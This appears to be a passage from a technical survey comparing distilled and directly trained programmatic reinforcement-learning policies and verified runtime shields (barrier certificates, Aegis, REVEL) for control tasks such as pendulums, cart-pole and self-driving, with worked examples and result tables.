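In this language, the choice between grammar rules and the jump at each condition have no gradient, so π-PRL replaces both with smooth versions. It builds one large tree that contains every program up to a fixed depth and gives each grammar choice a probability. Each condition becomes a number between 0 and 1, and the program mixes its two branches in that proportion. To raise the return, training alternates between adjusting the numbers inside the programs and the probabilities of the grammar choices. At the end, π-PRL keeps the most probable structure and trains its numbers further.

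Qiu and Zhu compared the result with programs distilled in the style of NDPS and with VIPER trees. The distilled programs use the same language, so for them the comparison isolates the effect of the teacher. The returns are averages of three runs:

| Task | Network | Distilled tree | Distilled program | Direct program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 14,627 | 2,810 | 3,569 | 10,773 |
| Hopper | 3,634 | 2,995 | 1,646 | 3,535 |
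| Walker | 4,752 | 1,714 | 3,672 | 5,178 |
| Ant | 5,786 | 3,504 | 4,875 | 5,680 |
| Bipedal walker | 287 | 252 | 273 | 274 |
| Swimmer | 335 | 334 | 335 | 340 |
| Reacher | −5.01 | −4.79 | −5.79 | −5.05 |
| Pendulum | −146 | −149 | −146 | −144 |

The distilled half-cheetah program scores 11,058 below the network. The direct program recovers 7,204 of this gap, so at least that much is projection loss and at most 3,854 is due to the limits of the program class. On the walker, the direct program beats the network, so restricting the policy to this class loses nothing relative to this teacher. On the swimmer, the bipedal walker and the pendulum, distilling from the teacher does no measurable harm. Qiu and Zhu also tried their own implementation of PROPEL and found no significant improvement over a single projection.

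Projection can exaggerate a neural teacher's bias, as happened in one maze experiment. A four-legged robot had to reach one of three goals, and the teacher reached one of them more reliably than the others. The distilled program sometimes sent the robot towards that goal when the target was a different one. On average, the robot finished with 33% of the original distance left, compared with 11% under the teacher and 10% under the direct program.

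However, these programs are only partly symbolic. Their conditions remain gradual, so the robot often follows a mixture of branches. In the maze, the program mixes skills (walking up, down, left and right) that are neural networks trained beforehand.

### The loss from making a program discrete

Turning a gradual program into an ordinary one creates a gap of its own. Suppose training ends with a probability of 0.3 for a program that always outputs 0. The other 0.7 belongs to a program that outputs 1 if a condition holds and −1 otherwise, and in the current state the condition has the value 0.9. Then:

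```
during training:            0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × -1) = 0.56
most probable program only: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × -1                   = 0.80
with a hard condition:      1
```

Making a program discrete after training can change its actions. For example, training may have tuned the program's parameters for an action of 0.56, but the final program outputs 1. *DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) found that this mismatch can ruin a policy. On a course where a half-cheetah jumps over hurdles, making the program discrete cut π-PRL's return from 250 to −849, and further training only raised it to −444.

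DiPRL uses almost the same class, if-then-else programs with linear conditions, but makes the structure nearly discrete during training. It maximises the return minus a penalty on the entropy H of the structure probabilities, which is zero when one structure has all the probability. An automatic rule adjusts the penalty so that the search can explore early on and has to commit later. Hu and colleagues justify this with a bound:

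```
change in return ≤ Δ / (1 - γ) × m,     m ≤ 1 - exp(-H)
```

Here m is the probability of the deleted parts, and Δ bounds the difference between their Q-values and those of the remaining parts. With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 1, deleting parts with total probability 0.3 could change the return by up to 30, and deleting parts with total probability 0.01 by up to 1.

The bound covers the step from 0.56 to 0.80 in the example but not the step from 0.80 to 1, because it leaves the conditions gradual. The omission matters because hard conditions probably caused most of π-PRL's performance loss on the hurdles, where its structure was already almost certain before the collapse. DiPRL's programs nevertheless performed well after both steps in the experiments. In DoorKey, DiPRL's return was 0.95 before and after, while π-PRL's fell from 0.63 to 0.32.

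For the comparison with distillation, VIPER built trees of depth 6 from a network trained with PPO. All returns are averages over three seeds:

| Task | Network | VIPER | π-PRL | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −63 | −68 | −89 | −80 |
| Mountain car | −99 | −97 | −172 | −111 |
| DoorKey | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Lunar lander | 283 | 164 | 257 | 260 |

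VIPER wins on two tasks and DiPRL on two. Even DiPRL's wins do not measure projection loss, because the two classes differ. A VIPER tree tests one variable at a time, whereas a single DiPRL condition can combine them all, as in its program for cart-pole:

```
if -0.16 - 0.31*position - 2.1*velocity - 6.6*angle - 2.3*angular velocity > 0:
    push left
else:
    push right
```

DiPRL also scores far higher than VIPER on the hurdles (724 against −1,107), but VIPER's teacher earned −780 there. The result shows the danger of relying on a bad teacher, but it is weak evidence about distilling a good one.

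### Training an ordinary tree by policy gradient

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduces SYMPOL, which avoids the final conversion. It trains an ordinary decision tree with one feature per test and a depth of up to 7. The tree makes hard decisions throughout, and only the gradient calculation treats them as gradual. If a test produces 0.6, the tree rounds it to 1 and takes the corresponding branch, but the gradient calculation uses the slope of the smooth curve at 0.6 to adjust the cut-off. PPO uses these gradients to raise the return, as it would for a network. A neural network estimates values during training, but only the tree chooses actions.

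Changing a test near the top of a tree can reroute every state below it, which makes training unstable. SYMPOL compensates by collecting more experience between updates as training progresses. After pruning, its trees had about 50 nodes on average.

Marton and colleagues argue that distilling afterwards causes "information loss", because the policy that training optimised differs from the one that people read and use. Their distilled trees lost a great deal:

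| Task | Network | Distilled tree, depth 5 | Distilled tree, depth 8 | SYMPOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −97 | −75 | −80 |
| Mountain car (continuous) | 95 | 97 | 96 | 94 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −1,251 | −854 | −323 |
| Lunar lander | 241 | −197 | −150 | −57 |

These students were trained with a version of DAgger. VIPER gave similar results on the three tasks with discrete actions, including −169 on lunar lander at depth 8.

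A directly trained tree has no information loss because the trained policy is also the deployed one, but it can still perform poorly. The VIPER trees of Hu and colleagues averaged 164 on lunar lander with a depth of 6. SYMPOL's policy class includes these trees, so it apparently failed to find trees that score over 200 points more than its own. Longer training may explain part of the difference, as the teacher for the VIPER trees was trained for four million steps and SYMPOL for one million.

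The pendulum figures also reflect one distillation set-up more than distillation in general. Qiu and Zhu's distilled trees earned −149 on the pendulum task, within 3 points of their teacher.

### What a teacher still offers

One argument for distillation is that matching a teacher's actions is easier than searching for a policy that maximizes return. NDPS's failure without a teacher on the harder race track suggests this, and Qiu and Zhu concede that imitation is a much simpler problem than full reinforcement learning.

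*Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) also supports this side, although it proposes a direct method. Its algorithm, DTPO, computes how the policy gradient would change the action probabilities in each visited state, then fits a new tree to the changed probabilities. With at most 16 leaves, DTPO scored −628 on a pendulum with discrete actions, compared with −207 for VIPER. On cart-pole, DTPO scored 494 and VIPER 367, but VIPER's teacher averaged only 306.

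A teacher can also reduce the number of environment steps needed, but only when it is used to train several students. In Hu and colleagues' lunar lander experiments, the network trained for 4 million steps, and VIPER needed another 100,000 to extract a tree. DiPRL, which learns without a teacher, was also given 4 million steps, so training one student takes about as many steps either way. Ten trees of different sizes would take 5 million steps by distillation and 40 million by direct training. This saving matters most when each step is slow or expensive. It matters less in a fast simulator, where SYMPOL completes a million steps in about 30 seconds.

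The main drawback of imitation is that the expert's quality limits the imitator. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this limit but also points out that learning from reward alone is often impractical where interaction is costly. *The Blindfolded Controller* (2026) combines the two approaches, first training a policy by imitation and then improving it through reinforcement learning.

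Symbolic policies can also be distilled first and then optimised directly. The method of Andriushchenko and colleagues can take a tree that copies a given policy and search for a smaller one, judging candidates by their actual performance. On a network protocol with 1.5 million states, it cut a tree from 236 tests to 22 and lost less than 1% of the performance. For a small task with a complete model, direct optimisation alone is the better choice, because it can prove how good its tree is. Elsewhere, the results are mixed but favour distilling first and then optimising the student's return, if a good teacher is available.

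### Where direct methods stop scaling

Exact methods have to list every state. Dividing each of cart-pole's four variables into 20 intervals gives 160,000 states, 20 times as many as in SPOT's largest task. Lunar lander has six continuous variables and two leg contacts, so the same division gives 256 million states. Andriushchenko and colleagues can handle hundreds of thousands of states when they search for a tree from scratch, but only if a small tree with good performance exists. The number of possible trees also grows very quickly with depth, which is why OMDT and SPOT stop at depth 3 or 4 in these experiments.

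Gradient methods do not need a list of states, but they have to represent many alternatives at once. The computation needed to run π-PRL's tree of programs grows exponentially with program depth, and SYMPOL's full tree doubles in size with every level. The programming languages are also limited. DiPRL's has no loops or memory, so the method may produce a poor program when a good one would need them.

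This limit is clearest in the robot mazes. When Qiu and Zhu replaced the pretrained neural skills with linear formulas, the program for the three-goal maze left the robot with 87% of the original distance still to go.

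## A verified program that guards the network it imitates

Zhu and colleagues conjecture that a linear program can often meet safety requirements even if it performs worse than the neural network. They cite earlier experiments in which a robot with a linear policy could stand up but never learned an efficient gait. They therefore leave the network in control and use the verified program only as a shield.

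The network needs a shield because the safety proof covers only the program. Suppose the two are balancing a pendulum and choose almost the same push in 99.99% of states. In the remaining 0.01%, the network's push could topple the pendulum. Better imitation makes such states rarer, but no number of test runs can rule them out. A proven limit on how far the network's push can differ from the program's would help, but obtaining one requires analysing the network itself.

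### A linear copy of the pendulum controller

The main example is an inverted pendulum with two state variables, the angle and the angular velocity. Both start within 20 degrees (or degrees per second) of zero, and a state is unsafe if either one reaches 90. The controller chooses an action at fixed intervals and holds it constant in between. The sketch is a linear formula with two blanks, θ1 and θ2:

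```
action = θ1 * angle + θ2 * angular velocity
```

To fill the blanks, Zhu and colleagues let the program control the pendulum and add up a score over the states it visits. The search maximises the expected total:

```
-(program's action - network's action)²    in a safe state
-MAX                                       in an unsafe state
```

MAX is a large constant. Because the program is in control, the score covers the states that the program's own mistakes lead to, as in DAgger. The penalty matters most where the network is unsafe. A program that copies an unsafe network perfectly has no action error, but it still incurs a penalty of MAX for every unsafe state it reaches, so the search favours a program that departs from the network there. The penalty doesn't guarantee safety by itself, since the sampled runs may miss the dangerous states.

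The search starts with both blanks at zero and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a random direction in which to change the pair (θ1, θ2).
2. Run the program with the pair shifted slightly along that direction, and again with the opposite shift.
3. Move the pair towards the better score, further if the difference is larger.

The search uses only simulated runs and the network's outputs, not its weights. For the pendulum, it finds θ1 = −12.05 and θ2 = −5.87, with the angle in radians. If the pendulum leans 10 degrees (0.175 radians) to the right and is falling further at 5 degrees per second (0.087 radians per second), the action is −2.10 − 0.51, or about −2.6, a push to the left. If it leans 10 degrees to the right but is swinging back at 20.5 degrees per second, the two terms cancel and the program applies no force.

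### The three conditions of a barrier certificate

The proof has to show that the pendulum never reaches an unsafe state under this program, however long it runs. Zhu and colleagues look for an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system never leaves. They describe the set with a barrier certificate, a function E that satisfies three conditions:

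```
1.  E(s) > 0             for every unsafe state s
2.  E(s) ≤ 0             for every starting state s
3.  E(s') - E(s) ≤ 0     whenever the program takes the system from s to s'
```

E is at or below zero at the start of a run, and no step can raise it, so it never becomes positive. Every unsafe state has a positive E, so the run cannot reach one. This proof covers runs of any length, unlike the 10-step proof for the cart-pole tree.

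A made-up system with one variable shows the conditions at work. An object at position x moves to x + a when the controller chooses action a, and the program chooses a = −0.5x, which halves the distance to zero at every step. The object starts between −1 and 1, and positions at or beyond 3 on either side are unsafe. Take E(x) = x² − 4:

```
1.  unsafe states:     x² - 4 ≥ 9 - 4 = 5
2.  starting states:   x² - 4 ≤ 1 - 4 = -3
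3.  one step:          (0.5x)² - x² = -0.75x² ≤ 0
```

All three conditions hold, and the invariant is the interval from −2 to 2.

For real systems, E is a polynomial of a chosen degree, usually 4, with unknown coefficients, and a constraint solver looks for coefficients that satisfy the conditions. A degree-4 polynomial has 15 coefficients if the system has two variables, but 4,845 if it has 16, so the computation grows quickly for larger systems. If the solver finds no certificate, the program may still be safe, because the proof might need a higher degree.

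### From a failed proof to a new branch

One linear formula may not be enough for all starting states. Zhu and colleagues then divide the starting states in a loop known as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

1. Pick a starting state that no invariant covers yet, and begin with a region around it as large as the whole starting set.
2. Search for a linear program for the starting states in this region, and try to prove it safe.
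3. If the proof fails, halve the size of the region and go back to step 2.
4. If it succeeds, keep the program together with its invariant.
5. Look for a starting state that none of the invariants covers. If there is one, it is the counterexample from which the loop continues at step 1. If there is none, stop.

Their example is the Duffing oscillator, a mass on a spring that gets stiffer as it stretches, with position x and velocity y. The first program, 0.39x − 1.41y, has an invariant that leaves out the starting state (2.249, 2). Starting from this counterexample, the loop finds a second program whose invariant covers the rest:

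```
if E1(x, y) <= 0:     return 0.39*x - 1.41*y
elif E2(x, y) <= 0:   return 0.88*x - 2.34*y
else:                 abort
```

The program never reaches the last line from a permitted starting state. The counterexample here is a state the proof does not cover, and the first program may well be safe there. By contrast, the counterexample Z3 found for the toy Pong tree was a ball the tree really misses.

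Unlike the branches in NDPS's racing programs, these branches mark where each proof holds. They do not show where the network changes its behaviour, so they do not help a person understand it. The formulas they return are easy to read, but the conditions are not, because each is a polynomial with up to 15 terms.

### The shield at runtime

Once the program and its invariant exist, the shield makes one check per step:

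```
a  = network(s)
s' = next state that the model predicts for action a
if E(s') <= 0:   apply a
else:            apply program(s)
```

If the current state is inside the invariant, the next state will be too, because either the shield has checked that the network's action keeps it there, or the program acts instead and the third condition guarantees it. This proof covers the network and shield together and requires no assumptions about the network, so it would hold even if the network chose its actions at random. When there are several branches, the shield checks all the invariants and uses the program whose invariant contains the current state.

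Safety therefore does not require the program to imitate the network, but imitation is meant to make interventions rare. The program's action always leads to a state inside the invariant. If the network chooses a similar action, it reaches a nearby state, which is also inside unless the program's next state is close to the edge. So Zhu and colleagues expect a shield distilled from the network to intervene rarely, and the combined system to perform almost as well as the network alone.

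The expectation held in the 90-degree task, where the shield never intervened. Zhu and colleagues then tightened the safety limit to model a Segway, which must not swing far, and counted any angle or angular velocity of 30 or more as unsafe. They kept the old network, which had not been trained to respect this limit, and synthesised a new program and invariant. In 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each, the pendulum entered the unsafe region 41 times under the network alone and never with the shield, which overrode 414 of the 5 million decisions, or 0.008%.

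### What the intervention rate measures

The intervention rate is a practical measure of mismatch because it counts only disagreements that would take the system out of the proven region. An engineer can record it while the system is running, without a reward function. But a low rate does not mean the program resembles the network. In the one-variable example, suppose the program chooses −0.5 at x = 1 and the network chooses +0.5. These actions push in opposite directions, but the network's action moves the system to 1.5, which is still inside the invariant, so the shield does not intervene.

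The rate also depends on which certificate the solver finds. At x = 1.8, a network action of +0.3 leads to 2.1. With E = x² − 4, the shield intervenes, although the program could have brought the object back from 2.1. The function x² − 8.9 also meets all three conditions and would have allowed the action. Zhu and colleagues saw the same effect on real tasks, where higher-degree certificates reduced interventions but took longer to evaluate. An engineer could therefore lower the rate with a different certificate, without making the program more like the network.

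Averaging over long runs makes the intervention rate look lower than it is while the pendulum is still swinging. In a related pendulum task, the network took about 44 steps to bring the pendulum to rest, less than 1% of a run. If the 30-degree version settles equally fast, most of the 5 million decisions came after the pendulum was already upright. If all 414 interventions happened before then, they would make up about 1% of the decisions in that period.

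Finally, the rate counts all interventions equally, whether they block a useless action or one the network needs for its task. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) addresses this problem for AI agents that use software tools. A shield that always halts the agent would meet any safety limit but be useless, so the method searches for a shield that forbids as little as possible, weighting each forbidden action by how often a goal-directed reference policy uses it. Zhu and colleagues pursue a similar aim indirectly, by keeping the backup program close to the network.

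### Fifteen systems

The full evaluation by Zhu and colleagues covers 15 control systems, again with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. The pendulum in this table is a third version of the task, with a 23-degree limit. "Unsafe runs" counts failures of the network without a shield, and "branches" is the number of linear formulas in the program.

| System | Variables | Unsafe runs | Branches | Synthesis time | Overhead | Interventions |
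|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven easier systems | 2–4 | 0 | 1 | 41–168 s | 2–9% | 0 |
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 2 | 67 s | 6.4% | 185 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 3 | 1,107 s | 9.7% | 65 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 4 | 998 s | 5.6% | 1,799 |
| Self-driving | 4 | 61 | 1 | 185 s | 4.7% | 236 |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 36 | 1 | 183 s | 8.7% | 64 |
| Platoon of 4 cars | 8 | 8 | 4 | 609 s | 3.2% | 8 |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 16 | 40 | 1 | 1,217 s | 6.1% | 1,080 |
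| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 1 | 618 s | 21.3% | 93,703 |

The seven easier systems include a satellite, a car suspension and a data centre cooling system. With the shield, none of the 15 systems had an unsafe run. The shields added little computing time, except on the oscillator.

The number of interventions per unsafe run varies widely. It is close to 1 for the quadcopter, the pendulum and the four-car platoon, so in these systems the shield seems to act about once for each failure it prevents. It is 38 for cart-pole and about 250 for the oscillator, where the shield overrides almost 2% of all decisions. Zhu and colleagues judged 74% of the oscillator's interventions effective, which leaves more than 24,000 that were not.

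The programs alone would also be safe, but they take longer than the network to reach a steady state. On the 23-degree pendulum, the program needs about 59 steps compared with the network's 44, and on the self-driving task it needs 514 compared with 146. The shield avoids this distillation gap by leaving the network in control.

#### Changed environments

Zhu and colleagues also changed the physics or the surroundings after training. They did not retrain the network but synthesised a new single-branch program for each changed environment:

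| Change | Unsafe runs | Synthesis time | Overhead | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, pole 0.15 m longer | 3 | 239 s | 2.9% | 8 |
| Pendulum, 0.3 kg heavier | 77 | 581 s | 8.1% | 8,748 |
| Pendulum, 0.15 m longer | 76 | 483 s | 6.5% | 7,060 |
| Self-driving, new obstacle | 203 | 392 s | 8.4% | 108,320 |

The shields again prevented every failure, and synthesis took less than ten minutes each time. But on the self-driving task, the shield intervened more than 500 times for each unsafe run. The obstacle was not in the network's training environment, so the network probably kept steering towards it and the shield kept overriding those actions. Making the program imitate the network more closely could not fix this, because a program that copied the network there would be unsafe. A high intervention rate may therefore mean that the network no longer suits its environment, in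 which case the remedy is to retrain it.

### A shield that does not imitate the network

Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, tested whether a different kind of program makes a better shield. Their method, Aegis, also uses a linear backup policy, but it deliberately does not copy the network, on the grounds that an unsafe teacher may pass on unsafe behaviour. It starts from a linear quadratic regulator, the classical controller that Bastani and colleagues used as a stable teacher, and adjusts it until a proof covers all starting states. The shield for one pendulum looks like this:

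```
k = -1.913 * angle + 0.989 * angular velocity
if |network's action - k| > 0.22:   apply k
else:                               apply the network's action
```

Shi and colleagues reran the 2019 method on eight systems to compare it with Aegis. Over 1,000 runs per system, Aegis intervened 313 times on average, compared with 473 for the 2019 shields. Nearly two thirds of the difference comes from one cart-pole system, and on four of the eight systems the reduction is under 17%. Aegis also used less than half the computing time, because its check is linear instead of a polynomial of degree 4.

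The experiment separates necessary interventions, which prevent a violation, from unnecessary ones, without which the run would still have been safe. The share of necessary interventions was 10.2% higher with Aegis. These counts are hard to interpret because every intervention changes the rest of the run and can create dangers that the network alone would never have met. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that a shield must imitate the network to interrupt it rarely. The evidence is inconclusive because Aegis changed both the backup policy and the rule for intervening.

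The new rule also no longer guarantees safety. The 2019 shield checks whether the next state lies in the invariant, while Aegis checks only whether two actions are similar, and its proof covers only the linear policy acting alone. In the one-variable example, a network that always adds 1.6 to the program's action moves the object from 1 to 2.1, 2.65, 2.93 and 3.06, which is unsafe. An Aegis-style shield with a threshold above 1.6 would never intervene.

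Aegis chooses its threshold by Bayesian optimisation in simulation, so the evidence for its safety comes from test runs. Shi and colleagues saw no violations in 1,000 runs per system, which is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The proof about the backup policy did not protect the combined system when they replaced the optimised thresholds with random ones. An average of 117 runs in 1,000 were then unsafe, compared with 79 without any shield.

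Even rare interventions can hurt performance. On average, the networks reached a steady state in 13.3 steps alone and 23.6 steps with Aegis, while the linear policies took 25.1 steps alone. By this measure, the shield removed most of the networks' advantage over the linear policies. Results differed between systems, but a low intervention count does not prove that a shielded network performs as well as it did alone.

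### What the guarantee depends on

Both the certificate and the runtime check use equations for how the system moves. If the equations are unknown, Zhu and colleagues suggest inferring them from experiments, but then the proof holds only for the inferred system. A heavier rider on the Segway could invalidate the proof without the shield detecting it. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) partly addresses this problem with a monitor that evaluates the certificate on the states a deployed system visits and raises an alarm when the evidence against the certificate is strong enough. The monitor needs no model of the dynamics, but it can react to violations of the certificate's conditions only after they happen.

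The equations must also be polynomials, so Zhu and colleagues replace functions such as the sine with the first terms of their Taylor series. With two terms, x − x³/6, the error is less than 0.1% at 30 degrees but 7.5% at 90. The approximation is therefore worst near the edge of the original safe region, though this matters less if the invariant stays well inside it.

The proof also approximates time. It moves the system forward in steps using Euler's method, which estimates each change by multiplying the current rate of change by the step length. The proof therefore does not cover the method's error or what happens between steps. At 90 degrees per second, the pendulum moves 0.9 degrees between checks 0.01 seconds apart, so a careful engineer would leave a margin of at least that size.

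The value of the proof also depends on how "unsafe" is defined. The same network was safe in every test with a limit of 90 degrees but failed 41 times with a limit of 30. Verification cannot determine which limit a rider needs, and the shield will permit any danger that the definition leaves out. Shi and colleagues add that both their method and the 2019 one require convex safe regions, which have no holes or dents. Limits on speed or angle fit this requirement, but a free space with an obstacle in the middle does not, so a single certificate would have to keep the car on one side of the obstacle.

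### Proofs for the network itself

Many recent shields don't use a distilled program. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the shield from a symbolic model of the task and a safety property, and *Follow the STARs* (2025) places shields over already-trained policies. Anderson and colleagues keep the symbolic policy but update it during training, which also updates the shield.

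Neural network verification has also improved since 2019, which weakens the original reason for proving properties only of a program. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, start with a barrier certificate for the neural policy itself. The certificate is a second neural network, and its conditions are almost the same three as above. When a new obstacle appears, they change the certificate only in a box around the obstacle. They first recompute only the certificate's last layer there by solving a linear program. If that fails, they also adjust the policy inside the box, and as a last resort they retrain both there.

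This restored the proof after every new obstacle on four small benchmarks, including a pendulum and mountain car. The first repair on the pendulum took 932 seconds, and the next two took less than 90 seconds each. Retraining everything from scratch failed within two hours. The average reward fell by 16.2%.

Lv and colleagues also compared repair with a shield over 200 runs. With three new obstacles on one benchmark, the shield intervened 1,354 times, took 573 seconds in total and succeeded in 97% of runs. Repair took 96 seconds and succeeded in all of them. But this shield plans ahead with a model when it intervenes, which takes far more computation than evaluating a linear program, so the result does not carry over to the 2019 method. Repair is also done only once, so it saves time only after enough runs. On another benchmark with one obstacle, repair took 50 seconds and the shield took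 102 seconds over 200 runs, so the shield would have taken less time for fewer than about 100 runs.

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) combines the two approaches. Before deployment, a verifier identifies the inputs for which the network's safety module provably meets the safety properties. The shield then checks actions only on the remaining inputs. If the verifier can certify most inputs, the shield rarely has to act, even though nobody has distilled the network into a program.

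## Projecting onto provably safe policies during training

Zhu and colleagues' 2019 shield protects a network that has finished training. But a network that learns on a real machine can do damage during training, because it learns by trying actions, including bad ones. Anderson and colleagues designed REVEL ("reinforcement learning with verified exploration") to keep every policy safe throughout training. REVEL starts with a simple shield and replaces it with better ones as the network improves.

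REVEL follows PROPEL's cycle of neural training and projection, but requires the projected policy to be provably safe. It proves safety only for the symbolic shield, not for each new version of the network, because the best verifiers of the time could not verify any network from REVEL's test tasks within half an hour.

### The combined policy

The policy that acts during training consists of a network f, a shield g and an inductive invariant φ for the shield. It also needs a worst-case model P, which maps a state and an action to a set containing every possible next state.

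```
h(s) = f(s)   if every state in P(s, f(s)) lies in φ
       g(s)   otherwise
```

Suppose the object from the previous section, which moves from x to x + a, is also pushed by a disturbance w of up to 0.1 in either direction. The object starts between −1 and 1, and positions at or beyond 3 on either side are unsafe. With the shield a = −0.5x, the interval from −1 to 1 is an invariant, because the shield halves the distance to zero and the disturbance adds at most 0.1.

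Suppose the object is at 0.8. If the network proposes +0.05, the next position is between 0.75 and 0.95, so the shield allows the action. If it proposes +0.15, the next position could be 1.05, which is far from the unsafe region but outside the invariant, so the shield applies −0.4 instead.

### Lifting, updating and projecting

REVEL needs a hand-made shield with a safety proof to begin with. Each round then has three steps:

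1. Lift: train a network to imitate the current shield, for example with DAgger.
2. Update: improve the network by policy gradient while the combined policy acts. The shield and its invariant stay fixed.
3. Project: search for a provably safe shield that is close to the combined policy, and compute its invariant.

The combined policy checks every action the network proposes, so a poor imitation of the shield in the first step can reduce the return but cannot make the policy unsafe. The same holds for the second step, however badly the gradient changes the network. A reviewer of the paper worried about the first step because a network never imitates a shield exactly, but dropped the objection after Anderson and colleagues replied.

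The third step can give the network more freedom. The verifier builds the invariant from the states the shield can reach, so a shield that behaves more like the network should have an invariant that covers more of the states the network usually visits.

### Abstract interpretation with intervals

REVEL obtains its proofs by abstract interpretation, a standard program verification technique that runs a program on sets of values, in the simplest case intervals, instead of single values. When the exact result would be too complicated, the method uses a simpler set that contains it. The computed set therefore includes every state that can occur and possibly some that never do.

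In the example, let the shield be a = −kx, so that the next position is (1 − k)x + w. The calculation can cover a whole range of k at once:

```
k                 between  0.1 and 0.5
1 - k             between  0.5 and 0.9
x                 between -1.0 and 1.0
(1 - k)*x         between -0.9 and 0.9
(1 - k)*x + w     between -1.0 and 1.0
```

The last interval lies inside the starting interval, so the object never leaves it. These five lines prove that every controller with k from 0.1 to 0.5 is safe.

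Rounding outwards can also make a proof fail even though the controller is safe. Suppose the program computes the same position with the formula x − kx + w. Plain interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated, so it adds a maximum of 1 for x, 0.5 for −kx and 0.1 for w. The upper limit grows to 1.6, then 2.5, then 3.85, which is unsafe, so the proof fails.

### The projection step

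The shields in REVEL are piecewise linear. Linear inequalities divide the state space into regions, and each region has its own linear policy. To find a shield closer to the combined policy, Anderson and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Pick a region and cut it in two with a plane.
2. In each half, fit a linear policy by imitation, using only coefficients that a proof covers.
3. Put the two new policies in place of the old one.
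4. Keep the split if it reduces the distance to the combined policy.
5. After a set number of attempts, compute an invariant for the best shield.

The published pseudocode splits the old shield in every attempt, rather than the best shield found so far. As written, it adds at most one region per projection, though the splits may have been meant to accumulate.

The safety constraint enters in the second step, which Anderson and colleagues describe in an appendix. It is a loop of its own:

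1. Draw a box around the current coefficients, larger than one gradient step. Search it for unsafe controllers and trim the box to exclude them, until abstract interpretation proves every controller in it safe.
2. Take a gradient step that reduces the imitation distance.
3. If the step has left the box, move to the nearest point inside.

Suppose k is 0.2 and the first box runs from −0.1 to 0.5. At k = −0.1 the shield pushes the object outwards until it passes 3. Raising the lower end of the box to 0.1 removes this controller, and the calculation above proves the remaining controllers safe. If the network tends to push outwards, imitation might move k to −0.05, and the third step would then set it to 0.1.

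A box makes the third step trivial, because the loop can clip each coefficient to its own range. The loop then draws a new box around the new coefficients. Over many steps the policy can move far from its starting point, although each proof covers only a small neighbourhood. Proving in advance which linear policies are safe would generally be intractable.

### How interventions slow learning

For the average cost of its shields, REVEL has PROPEL's regret bound with one additional term:

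```
expected regret ≤ constant × ( σ √(1/T + ε) + β + L ζ )
```

Here ζ is an upper limit on the probability that the shield acts, and L measures how quickly the gradient of the cost changes. If the constant and L are both 1 and the shield acts in 20% of steps, the new term is 0.2. More training rounds reduce this term only if the shield also acts less often.

The term arises because policy gradient measures how the cost changes with the network's weights. When the shield acts, the action does not depend on those weights, so the step contributes nothing to the estimate. The printed proof also bounds a covariance term only by a constant, which would remain even if the shield never acted. Bounding the missing part of the gradient directly avoids this constant. That part is at most ζ times the largest contribution of any single step, which is finite under the assumptions.

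The theorem relies on the same doubtful convexity assumption as PROPEL. It also compares the shields with the best possible shield, but REVEL returns the combined policy, so the theorem is more useful for explaining the effect of interventions than for predicting the final return.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) studies a closely related problem, which it calls action aliasing. In the example, proposals of +0.15 and +5 at position 0.8 both result in −0.4 and earn the same reward, so the network gets no indication that the first was almost acceptable. The paper analyzes safeguards that substitute the nearest safe action, but REVEL's shield has the same effect because it replaces all rejected actions in a state with one action.

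A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the distance between the proposed and executed actions. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing does more harm when training computes gradients through the safeguard than when it treats the safeguard as part of the environment. With a suitable penalty, however, computing gradients through the safeguard matched or outperformed the other approach on a range of tasks.

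### Ten tasks

Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten control tasks with five random seeds each, and synthesised five new shields per run. In the four road tasks, a car must reach a position without breaking a speed limit. In three others, a robot or car must avoid an obstacle, which lies beside the direct route, on it, or in the middle of a loop. The last three are mountain car, a pendulum with a limit on its angular velocity, and a cruise control task in which a car must follow another closely without hitting it.

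The experiments compared REVEL with DDPG, with a reward penalty for unsafe states, and with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which tries to keep expected violations below a limit. The table gives these two methods' average violations per training run and REVEL's computing time.

| Task | Violations, DDPG | Violations, CPO | Network training | Shield synthesis | Shield's share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
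| Mountain car | 0 | 3.6 | 1,900 s | 5,315 s | 74% |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 954 s | 9,401 s | 91% |
| Road, 2D | 113 | 71 | 1,015 s | 19,492 s | 95% |
| Noisy road | 1,130 | 8,526 | 962 s | 12,793 s | 93% |
| Noisy road, 2D | 107 | 0 | 935 s | 25,514 s | 96% |
| Obstacle beside route | 12 | 1 | 4,332 s | 27,818 s | 87% |
| Obstacle on route | 96 | 119 | 4,365 s | 21,661 s | 83% |
| Pendulum | 92 | 9,906 | 1,292 s | 113 s | 8% |
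| Cruise control | 4 | 673 | 1,097 s | 56 s | 5% |
| Loop round obstacle | 4,956 | 22 | 4,361 s | 15,892 s | 78% |

DDPG and CPO each violated the safety condition in eight of the ten tasks. The paper's table of violations has no column for REVEL, although one reviewer asked for its violation count. The proof implies that REVEL never violates the condition if the worst-case model is correct.

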